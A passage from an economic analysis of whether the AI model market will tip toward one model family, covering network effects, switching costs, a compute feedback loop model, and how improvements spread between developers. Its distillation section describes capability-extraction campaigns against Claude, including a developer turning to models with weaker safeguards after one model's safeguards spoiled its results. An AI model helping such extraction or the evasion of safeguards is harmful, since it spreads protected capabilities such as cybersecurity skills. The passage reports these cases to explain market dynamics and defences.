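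The effect could become stronger. Coworkers who share projects and instructions in one service have a reason to stay on it together. Asoni and colleagues also expect that developers may build models into platforms that connect different groups of users, such as buyers and sellers. An assistant that could book only with businesses on its own platform would become more useful with each business that joined.

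### Learning from usage data

In the "data flywheel", users generate data, the developer uses it to improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. Search engines benefit from this because every click indicates which result a user found useful. AI developers also learn from use. OpenAI, for instance, may train its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out.

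Conversations are harder to learn from than clicks, because a user who stops replying may have got a perfect answer or given up. Asoni and colleagues argue that this complexity makes it difficult to design a feedback loop as effective as the one in search. They add that repeatedly training models on text produced by earlier models can amplify errors. User feedback is probably clearer in programming, where the model's developer can see whether the user kept the suggested code and whether it passed its tests.

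Extra data also tends to become less useful as a family accumulates more of it. When a developer estimates something from a random sample, such as how often users reject a certain kind of answer, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. A family with 60 percent of the users would have an error about 18 percent smaller than a rival with 40 percent. If both had a hundred times as many users, both errors would be a tenth as large, and so would the gap between them. This kind of levelling-off allows two technologies to coexist in Arthur's model. Rare tasks are an exception, because perhaps only a very large family has enough examples to learn from.

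OpenAI's early experience suggests that data from users has given a model family only a weak advantage so far. ChatGPT had a hundred million users within two months of its launch, but Asoni and colleagues show that by the autumn of 2024 many models had passed GPT-4's score on a widely used test of knowledge across subjects. But the test uses exam-style questions, and data from conversations might help more with tone or with understanding vague requests.

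### Complementary tools

Users may choose a family because other companies' tools work with it, and toolmakers may support the family with the most users. Economists call this an indirect network effect. *The Evolution of Two-Sided Markets* (Zhu and Mitzenmacher, 2008) models how such markets develop over time. In the model, the outcome depends on the combined strength of the network effects on both sides, and the leader's advantage in market share shrinks when that combined strength is low.

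Much of what businesses invest in using AI goes into things they build themselves. *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the economic consultancy Fideres, argues that the model is easier to replace than the workflows, connectors and customised agents around it, or the staff trained on them. It compares this to SAP's business software, which companies rarely abandon because they have spent years adapting it to their operations.

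These investments create switching costs, but not necessarily increasing returns. A bank that has built its systems around GPT will find it expensive to move to Claude, but this gives a hospital choosing its first model no reason to prefer GPT. A bank that has built around Claude is equally hard for OpenAI to win over. Switching costs therefore mostly preserve existing market shares, and they contribute to tipping only if one customer's tools or trained staff become useful to others.

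Switching costs could grow, because developers have a reason to increase them. If competition keeps the price of tokens close to the cost of producing them, selling access to a model earns little profit. *Up the Stack* argues that AI companies' most likely route to lasting profits includes deliberately building switching costs, along with software and services for businesses.

### Defaults and bundling

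Many people use whatever assistant comes with their phone, browser or office software. According to *Three Strategic Bets*, Google defends its existing products by distributing Gemini widely. It can put Gemini in front of Android and Gmail users who weren't looking for a chatbot.

A default gives a family a head start that comes from the popularity of the phone or email service, so it works more like a higher k than a higher g. In this case it also works against tipping towards the leader, because it helps Google catch up with ChatGPT. Defaults would produce increasing returns if phone makers gave the best positions to whichever assistant was already most popular, or if the leading developer could use its revenue to buy those positions.

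A default is also weaker when the device offers alternatives. CCIA, a technology industry association that opposes early regulation of this market, notes that Samsung offers rival companies' models as well as its own.

### Memory and habit

A user doesn't have to explain her job, family and preferred writing style again to an assistant that remembers them. She also learns how to phrase requests to it and which mistakes to expect, so a new assistant seems worse at first, even if its model is better.

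When the leading model changes often, people can become less willing to switch. Suppose a rival's better model is worth an extra $10 a month to a user, and switching would take $30 worth of effort. If the rival keeps its lead for seven weeks, about the median that Epoch AI found for recent frontier models, the user gains only about $16 by switching, so it is better to wait for their current assistant to catch up.

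In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a survey of AI users, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found a possible sign of habit. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. This is a large difference, but the comparison may leave out people who disliked ChatGPT and stopped using it. Awan and colleagues also recruited mainly from technology forums, and over 80 percent of respondents used at least two assistants.

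People may also stay with a model because it suits them. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* lists costly experimentation, applications built around one model and real differences between models as competing explanations for why users stay. Only the first two are switching costs. Memory and habit, like a company's custom software, keep existing users with a model family without making it more attractive to new ones.

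### Differing tastes and the use of several families

Strong differences in taste delay tipping. If each user in Arthur's model favored one technology over the other by 40 units instead of 10, the lead needed for lock-in would rise from 21 to 81, and the average number of choices before lock-in would rise from 441 to 6,561. Arthur's example is cotton spinning, where two kinds of machine shared the market until the 1920s. The ring frame was more efficient, but the older spinning mule could handle more grades of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different grades.

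People seem to choose assistants for different reasons too. Awan and colleagues found that people were drawn to ChatGPT by its interface, to Claude by the quality of its answers and to Grok by its content policy, while DeepSeek spread by word of mouth. People also differ in how much they need a frontier model. Furman suggests that most may gain nothing from the very best model, just as a driver gains nothing from a car that does 500 miles an hour instead of 100, and that it may matter mainly for cybersecurity and some research.

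A person can also use several families at once, which economists call multi-homing. The urn formula assumes that a user who joins one family is lost to the others, but someone with both Claude and ChatGPT on her phone can choose between them for each task. She already knows how to use both, so switching takes almost no effort. Most of the 323 business leaders whom Asoni and colleagues surveyed also used several models, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?* reports their suggestion that firms do so to avoid becoming locked in.

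Multi-homing protects less against tipping than the number of accounts suggests. Someone who gives 95 percent of her tasks to one family and 5 percent to another still counts as a user of both, but the second family might not earn enough from users like her to pay for its next model.

### Interfaces, routers and platforms

Common interfaces make it easier for software developers to switch models. Many companies accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can sometimes switch by editing a web address and a model name. OpenAI and Google have also adopted the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. A connector that follows this standard can work with several families, which weakens the indirect network effect. Developers still have to test the new model and often rewrite their instructions for it.

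A router picks a model for each request, for example the cheapest one that can handle it. Users' habits and a family's fame then don't affect the choice, which could help small families. Routing could also concentrate use, because a small difference in price or quality can send every request of a certain type to the same model. But those requests can move away just as fast when a better model appears.

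Platforms such as Microsoft Azure and the design service Canva also choose models for their users. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) works out when competing platforms would choose the same one. It assumes that each platform picks one model, that users go to the platform whose model scores highest for them, and that a platform earns more from users it serves well.

Suppose half of the users are writers and half are programmers (these labels are illustrative). One model scores 0.90 with writers and 0.35 with programmers, and another scores 0.85 and 0.80. If two platforms both offer the second model, they split all the users and each earns 0.41. If one switches to the first model, it wins all the writers and earns 0.45, so the platforms end up with different models. In a second example, the two models have the same average scores as before, 0.625 and 0.825, but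 the second model scores higher with both groups. Both platforms then choose it, and the first model disappears from the market.

A new model can also replace two specialised ones. If the first example included a third model that scored 0.91 with writers and 0.77 with programmers, both platforms would adopt it. Programmers would then be worse off, because neither platform would offer the model that scored 0.80 with them. Users would still see two competing platforms, even though one family supplied both.

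These examples leave out prices and assume that each platform offers only one model, although Azure and OpenRouter offer many. But they show that a few platforms' decisions could tip the market even if users have no loyalty to any family. This matters especially for new developers, which, according to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, often try to grow by getting their assistants built into many platforms.

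### Video recorders and phones

VHS displaced Betamax, while the iPhone and Android have shared the phone market for well over a decade. Both markets had indirect network effects, from films for video recorders and apps for phones, so these effects alone can't explain the different outcomes.

| | VHS and Betamax | iPhone and Android | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of using both** | A second expensive machine | A second expensive phone | Often free, or a second subscription |
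| **Exchange between users** | A tape for one machine did not fit the other | Calls, email and websites work on both | Text and most files work with any family |
| **Cost of supplying both** | Shops had to stock each film twice | App makers write two versions but need no shelf space | Toolmakers can often use a common interface |
| **Differences between products** | Small for most buyers | Large differences in price and control | Vary by task |

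The most important difference is probably whether people with rival products can share things with each other. Someone who bought a Betamax recorder couldn't borrow a friend's VHS tapes, and as video shops stocked fewer Betamax films, the machine became less useful. An iPhone owner can call, email and send photographs to people with Android phones. The two phone systems also suit different buyers. Ma reports that Cox of Deutsche Bank describes Apple's as premium and tightly controlled and Android as larger and more customisable.

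Language models resemble phones on all four conditions, and the first makes their market even less likely to tip, because using a second family costs so little. Phones did not tip to a single system, but Microsoft's Windows phones still failed, partly because many app makers wrote only for the iPhone and Android, which already reached nearly all their customers. Small model families could fail in the same way if toolmakers decide that supporting two or three large ones is enough. Common interfaces reduce this risk because they make adding another family much less work than writing a phone app for a third system.

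## Whether revenue and compute reinforce a lead

Popularity can improve a model family even if nobody chooses it because other people use it. Users bring in revenue, which buys compute. The compute serves more users and helps to produce a better model, which attracts more users. You and Bye (2026) call this the compute feedback loop in *An update on AI's most important number*.

The loop from users to revenue to compute to better models, and back to users, strengthens a lead only if enough of the lead carries over at each step. A model family with 50 percent more users than its rival may not earn 50 percent more revenue, and a family with more revenue may not end up with more chips or a better model.

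### From users to money

Using AI ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, so a heavy user on a flat $20 subscription can cost the provider more than they pay. Providers respond by limiting use or sending easy questions to smaller models.

Anthropic's customers as a group now pay far more than it costs to serve them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the company's October 2026 prospectus that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after serving its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Marketing and fees to partners that resell Claude reduced the 85 cents to 66.

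Investors supply much more money than customers do. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $107.3 billion from its listing and a private share sale. That is more than three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Lenders had also committed money early. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom and Google, which profit when AI developers use Google's chips, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if payments stopped.

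Rivals can raise money too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure.

Some of the leader's revenue also goes to its rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, but they also sell it computing power and resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google alone. If Claude takes a customer from Gemini, Google loses a subscription but may earn more from renting out its chips. Google and Microsoft also bought shares in the private sale, as did the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

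### From money to chips

A developer can't immediately turn a sudden rise in revenue into compute. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, and many of its contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the chips. Its commitments total $900.9 billion, about half due by 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

Long contracts preserve a lead for a while after users start to leave, because the company keeps receiving chips. They also make overestimating demand very dangerous. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, because the company would go bankrupt if demand fell short.

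The world's supply of chips limits how much computing power all AI developers combined can buy. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Data centres also need large power connections and permits, which a company can't get immediately even if it has the money.

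So far, the leading developers have grown faster than the supply of compute by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their combined share started at 20 percent and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40 percent after two and a half years and over 80 percent after five. Until then, each can grow without taking chips from the other. After that, one can grow faster than world supply only if the other grows more slowly. By May 2026, rental prices for AI chips had already risen by about 30 percent that year.

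A developer's chip count is only a rough guide to how many users it can serve. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. Agents keep a lot of text in memory, and the newest Nvidia systems have more and faster memory. By this estimate, one GB300 chip can do the work of eight older H200s, although in a test with a real model the GB300 reached only about half its calculated output. A developer that gets new chips early could therefore gain more capacity than its chip count suggests.

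### From chips to a better model

A developer has to divide its chips between serving customers and training the next model. The more users a model family has, the more of its compute it needs just to keep them.

OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D) in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026 and at least 66 percent on training, research and internal use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic. If both splits applied to that compute, OpenAI would have had only about 1.1 times as much for R&D. This calculation is rough because Anthropic's split comes from a later period and measures spending instead of chips.

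R&D compute doesn't guarantee a good model either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an assessment of the industry in the second quarter of 2026, argues that only five companies have been able to spend billions of dollars on a frontier model, and that three of them have had little success. Its main example is Meta, which it faults for poor management and frequent changes of leadership.

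### A simple model of the loop

The following model is an illustration, not a published result. Let R be family A's compute divided by family B's. Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so that A's lead in capability is k × ln R. Suppose also that users follow a logit rule, which economists often use to describe choices between similar products. The ratio of A's users to B's is then e^(b × lead), where b measures how strongly users respond to a difference in capability. Putting the two together gives

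ratio of users = e^(b × k × ln R) = R^(b × k).

If revenue is proportional to users and both families spend the same fraction of revenue on compute, each round of the loop raises the compute ratio to the power g = b × k. If A starts with 1.5 times as much compute as B, the ratio changes as follows:

| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
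| **g = 1.2** | 1.5 | 1.63 | 1.79 | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| **g = 0.8** | 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.04 |

This has the same form as the urn formula for users, and again the market tips only if g is above 1. That happens if a model family with twice as much compute as a rival earns more than twice as much revenue. With g at 1.2 it earns 2.3 times as much, and with g at 0.8 it earns 1.7 times as much.

Tipping through this loop would be slow unless g were well above 1. Developers order chips far ahead, so a round probably takes at least a year, and ten rounds would take a decade or more. But if g were 2, three rounds would turn a ratio of 1.5 into about 26.

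The loop can enlarge an advantage even if g is below 1. Suppose A's researchers are better than B's, so that A gains an extra 20 percent in every round. With g at 0.8, the ratio of A's compute to B's settles at 1.2^(1/(1 − 0.8)), or about 2.5, so B survives.

Investors can change whether A's lead grows or shrinks. With g at 1.2, A earns 1.63 units of revenue after one round for each unit that B earns. If investors then give each family one more unit, the compute ratio falls from the original 1.5 to 2.63/2, or about 1.3. If they give both of those units to A, the ratio rises to about 3.6. Existing contracts mostly slow the change, since part of next year's compute reflects decisions made a year or two ago.

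Several things could push g above 1. Users may care a lot about small differences in capability, especially when an error is expensive. Fixed costs also favour the larger family. If A earns 15 units and B earns 10, but each must spend 5 on staff and other costs before buying chips, A can buy twice as much compute as B with only 50 percent more revenue.

A shortage of chips tends to limit g. If both families have more customers than they can serve, A's chips limit how many users it can gain from its greater appeal, and some of the people it turns away will go to B. A can then increase its lead only by charging more for each unit of compute or by running its models more efficiently.

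### Diminishing returns to compute

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models with small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. They measure models by their loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token in a text, and assume that it depends on training compute C as follows:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

More compute can't remove the 1.7. Halving the rest takes almost 90 times as much compute.

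Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer, which always spends $1,000 on training, with a frontier developer whose spending starts at the same level and grows 3.57-fold a year. Each year, cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each computation 2.8 times as useful. With these numbers, the gap in loss widens for about 3.3 years and peaks at 0.20. After ten years it has shrunk to 0.09, even though the frontier developer now spends over 300,000 times as much. With an older estimate of how loss depends on compute, the gap peaks after about ten years.

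If users responded directly to differences in loss, g would fall as models grew. After a thousandfold increase in effective compute, another doubling reduces the loss only about a third as much as a doubling did before. A market could therefore begin with g above 1 and stop tipping once the models were large enough.

The paper compares a frontier developer with one whose budget never grows, so its results don't apply directly to GPT and Claude. For two frontier rivals, the same formula gives a smaller but more lasting difference. If one rival always has 50 percent more compute than the other, the reducible part of its loss stays about 6 percent lower, though the absolute gap shrinks as both improve.

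Gundlach and colleagues' data give the argument partial support. They used prices and test scores from Artificial Analysis to compare the best model overall with the best one that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. By May 2025 the gap had narrowed sharply on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This fits their calculation that a user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year. But when they compared the best models with small ones of a fixed size, the gap seemed constant or growing, a result they call inconclusive. A test with a maximum score also makes convergence look stronger than it is, because the leader has little room left to improve.

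Gundlach and colleagues raise the most important objection themselves, which is that a small difference in loss may correspond to a large difference in what a model can do. Suppose A makes a mistake on 0.5 percent of steps and B on 1 percent, and a single mistake ruins the task. On a task of 100 steps, A succeeds 61 percent of the time and B only 37 percent. If both halve their error rates, A's advantage shrinks there, but on a task of 200 steps it is almost the same as it was on 100 steps before the improvement. The leader would keep its advantage for as long as customers kept bringing it longer tasks. In the paper's model, too, large developers keep their advantage longer on tasks that require several correct answers.

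The assumption that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms is also doubtful. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to the final training of its models. A developer with more chips can test more ideas, and in the formula a better algorithm has the same effect as more compute. If the developer keeps its discoveries secret, comparing two training runs understates its advantage. AI systems that could do research themselves might increase that advantage further.

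Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their results hold for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error instead of predicting human text. Overall, the paper is strong evidence that cheap models will become good enough for tasks that stay the same, but much weaker evidence that the advantage of greater compute will disappear at the frontier.

### Who has the compute and the revenue

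Epoch AI estimates how much compute five of the largest developers used for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025. It measures compute in units of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Thousands of H100 equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 |
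| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615 | 551–700 |

The effective number of developers in this table is about 4.5 out of a possible 5, so compute was far from concentrated in one family. The intervals for the top two overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that how this compute is counted could change the estimates for both companies by 10 to 25 percent.

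OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Ownership is therefore concentrating in companies that mostly serve several model families.

Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI since then. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and that Anthropic's is nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, compared with the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. In 2025, Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's.

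Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal. That is about $68 billion a year. Revenue for the same quarter a year earlier was $1.4 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, and estimates of its run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) differ widely. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts it near $50 billion, while Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion in September.

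The companies also count revenue differently, so it is unclear which earned more. When customers buy tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share, as You and Bye explain. Both seem to be far ahead of the other developers whose main business is AI models, each of which had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026.

These figures allow a rough test of whether revenue and compute reinforce a lead. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.46 times Anthropic's compute and, on You and Bye's figures, about 2.3 times its revenue. If the effect were strong, OpenAI's lead would have grown. Instead, Anthropic appears to have overtaken it in revenue. Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, while OpenAI's was just over $40 billion by August. The Anthropic figure came from an unnamed source,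 but it is consistent with the third-quarter accounts.

You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical level of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, Anthropic overcame a large disadvantage in compute by making a better product, and the revenue from that product then paid for more compute. Revenue does seem to lead to more compute, but more compute hasn't reliably led to the more successful model. OpenAI's run rate also tripled in the year to August, so Anthropic's rise did not cause OpenAI to shrink.

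### When the leader runs short of chips

Anthropic's shortage of compute became obvious in the spring of 2026. Axios reported on 2 April that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages. When Anthropic restricted use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Amodei indicated that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than buy too much compute. Less than two weeks later, Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that frequent outages were pushing some business customers to competitors.

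Anthropic kept growing despite the shortage. Its revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by the end of March, and to more than $47 billion by May. It might have grown faster with more chips, but it treats its compute as a single shared resource, so it could also have moved some chips from research to serving customers. The limit on how many people it could serve was therefore partly due to its choice to keep compute for developing its next models.

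Demand exceeded capacity again in the third quarter. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts, and it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Revenue for each dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.70.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to models that users disliked and to strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Weaker demand can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic still needed a lot of expensive extra compute. But the effects of weaker demand and a chip shortage are hard to separate, and the shortage may have mattered less than the quality of rival models.

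In May 2026, Anthropic also agreed to rent extra capacity from a rival, taking all of Colossus 1, the data centre that xAI had built to train Grok. According to Parekh in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*, Colossus 1 had reportedly been running at 11 percent of its theoretical speed, compared with 40 percent or more at other developers. The deal moved compute from a model family with fewer users to one with more, much faster than anyone could have built a new data centre. It also gave the weaker family's owner new income, which by the time of the prospectus could reach $3.1 billion a month. From early 2027, either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice.

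## How improvements pass from one family to another

Improvements in how to build a model usually spread without a contract, unlike computing capacity such as Colossus 1, which Anthropic needed a contract to use. They may reach a rival through a research paper, published parameters, the model's own answers, a new employee or a shared supplier, though sometimes a rival only needs to hear that something works.

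### Published research

Developers can learn a method from a paper, such as the design of the transformer, but they still need engineers, data and chips to use it. Small teams can adopt a new method very quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Within days, a group at Berkeley had used a similar method to teach a small Qwen model to solve number puzzles, for about $30 of computing. Large developers take longer, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a big one.

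Patents have hardly slowed the spread of improvements between model families. Google has held an American patent on the transformer since 2019 but has never publicly enforced it against a rival, the way Polaroid enforced its patents on instant film. A developer that wants to keep a method to itself normally doesn't publish it.

### Open weights

If a developer publishes a model's parameters, rivals can download them within hours and have everything the model has learned. They can run the model, study its design and fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purposes. But they don't get the training data or the means to make a better successor, so a company that builds on Llama depends on Meta for the next version.

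Licences seem to be a weak barrier to improvements passing between model families. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. In about 15 percent of cases where one model descended from another, the two had different licences. Most changes were from restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to more permissive ones, sometimes in apparent conflict with the original terms.

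### How distillation works

Nobody can download GPT, Claude or Gemini, but anyone with access can collect their answers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it has four main steps:

1. The rival collects tasks that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing bugs in real programs.
2. It sends the tasks to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. Answers with the reasoning written out are especially valuable.
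3. It discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the answers that remain.

In the last step, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher used. The penalty is 1.39 when p is 0.25 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total penalty. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that the student doesn't need the teacher's source code or parameters.

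Developers also distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and can do so more efficiently than a rival. A developer can train the student on every probability the teacher calculated, say 70 percent for one word and 20 percent for another. A rival usually sees only the word the teacher produced, so it needs more examples.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 directly compares copying with learning independently. DeepSeek trained one copy of a Qwen model by trial and error, and it scored 47 percent on AIME, an American mathematics competition. It trained another copy on answers from R1, and that copy scored 73 percent, compared with 80 percent for R1 itself. The second copy's training set had only about 800,000 examples.

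A teacher can also grade a student's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of having Claude score answers against a set of criteria to guide reinforcement learning. A student trained this way isn't limited to imitating the teacher's answers. OpenAI similarly said, in a letter to a congressional committee quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, that Chinese developers had moved from extracting written reasoning to combining generated data, large-scale cleaning and reinforcement learning.

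A developer can start collecting a new model's answers almost immediately. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Copying takes longer because the developer still has to train and test the student model.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in February 2026 and seven that September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The September paper counts exchanges, each a request and Claude's response.

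| Developer and family | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | – | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
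| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | – | no count |

In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic had also reported 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two counts can't be added together.

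The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI then made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six companies, including StepFun, which was not on Anthropic's list. The agencies believe the companies distilled variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

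Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It had also not responded to the state-owned Global Times in June, Chen and Zhang reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). They quoted Tian Feng, who once led a research institute at SenseTime, as saying Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of distillation.

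China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless. It argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that the US is applying a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

American developers also distil rivals' models. Elon Musk confirmed in court that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, according to Techlusive's *Elon Musk reveals xAI relied on OpenAI models “partly” to train Grok* (2026). Improvements can also travel from China to the US. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But these examples don't rebut the specific complaint that the Chinese companies used fake accounts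 and hid who they were.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* notes that nobody outside Anthropic has verified its counts, and Anthropic has asked Congress to penalise the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a rival learned, because one programming task can take dozens of exchanges and Alibaba allegedly also used Claude for ordinary engineering work. Still, if only one in a hundred of Alibaba's exchanges became a training example, Alibaba would have 1.5 million examples, almost twice as many as DeepSeek used to train its student models.

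Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly sending some customers' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly did this almost 300,000 times in ten days. If this is true, some people who thought Moonshot's Kimi had caught up with Claude were reading Claude's answers.

### Defences against distillation

Developers try to identify distillers, ban their accounts and make their models' answers less useful for training. Claude, for instance, now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. The agencies also recommend varying the answers given to suspects, or secretly switching them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). But paying customers who are wrongly suspected then get worse answers.

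One case suggests that safeguards can stop distillation from one model but may only divert it to others. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model, both of which it thought had weaker safeguards. Skills that one family protects can therefore still spread from a rival family that has similar skills and protects them less well.

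Developers also find it hard to stop people from selling records of conversations on legitimate accounts. SenseTime allegedly bought such records from companies that relay users' requests to Claude.

### Staff and suppliers

A researcher who changes employers can bring knowledge that no paper or model contains, such as which experiments failed. California, where many leading developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law still forbids them from taking confidential files, but they can use their general skill and experience. Google DeepMind can restrict staff more in Britain, where it has reportedly kept some from joining rivals for up to a year.

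A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired several more OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT, and Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. They could start sharing what they knew at once, but Meta still had to build and train a model, Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026.

Suppliers often work for several developers. Data companies, for example, hire experts to write tasks and grade models' answers, and can tell from this work which skills a developer is trying to improve. After Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, one such company, in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google planned to stop using it. Contracts usually forbid a supplier from passing on one customer's data, but the supplier can use what it learned from that work to sell similar work to the next customer.

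Chipmakers spread improvements more openly. Nvidia publishes software that makes models run faster on its chips, and it has good reason to offer that software to every developer that might buy the chips.

### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was the first widely available model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said results improved with more of this training and with more computation per answer, but it didn't publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

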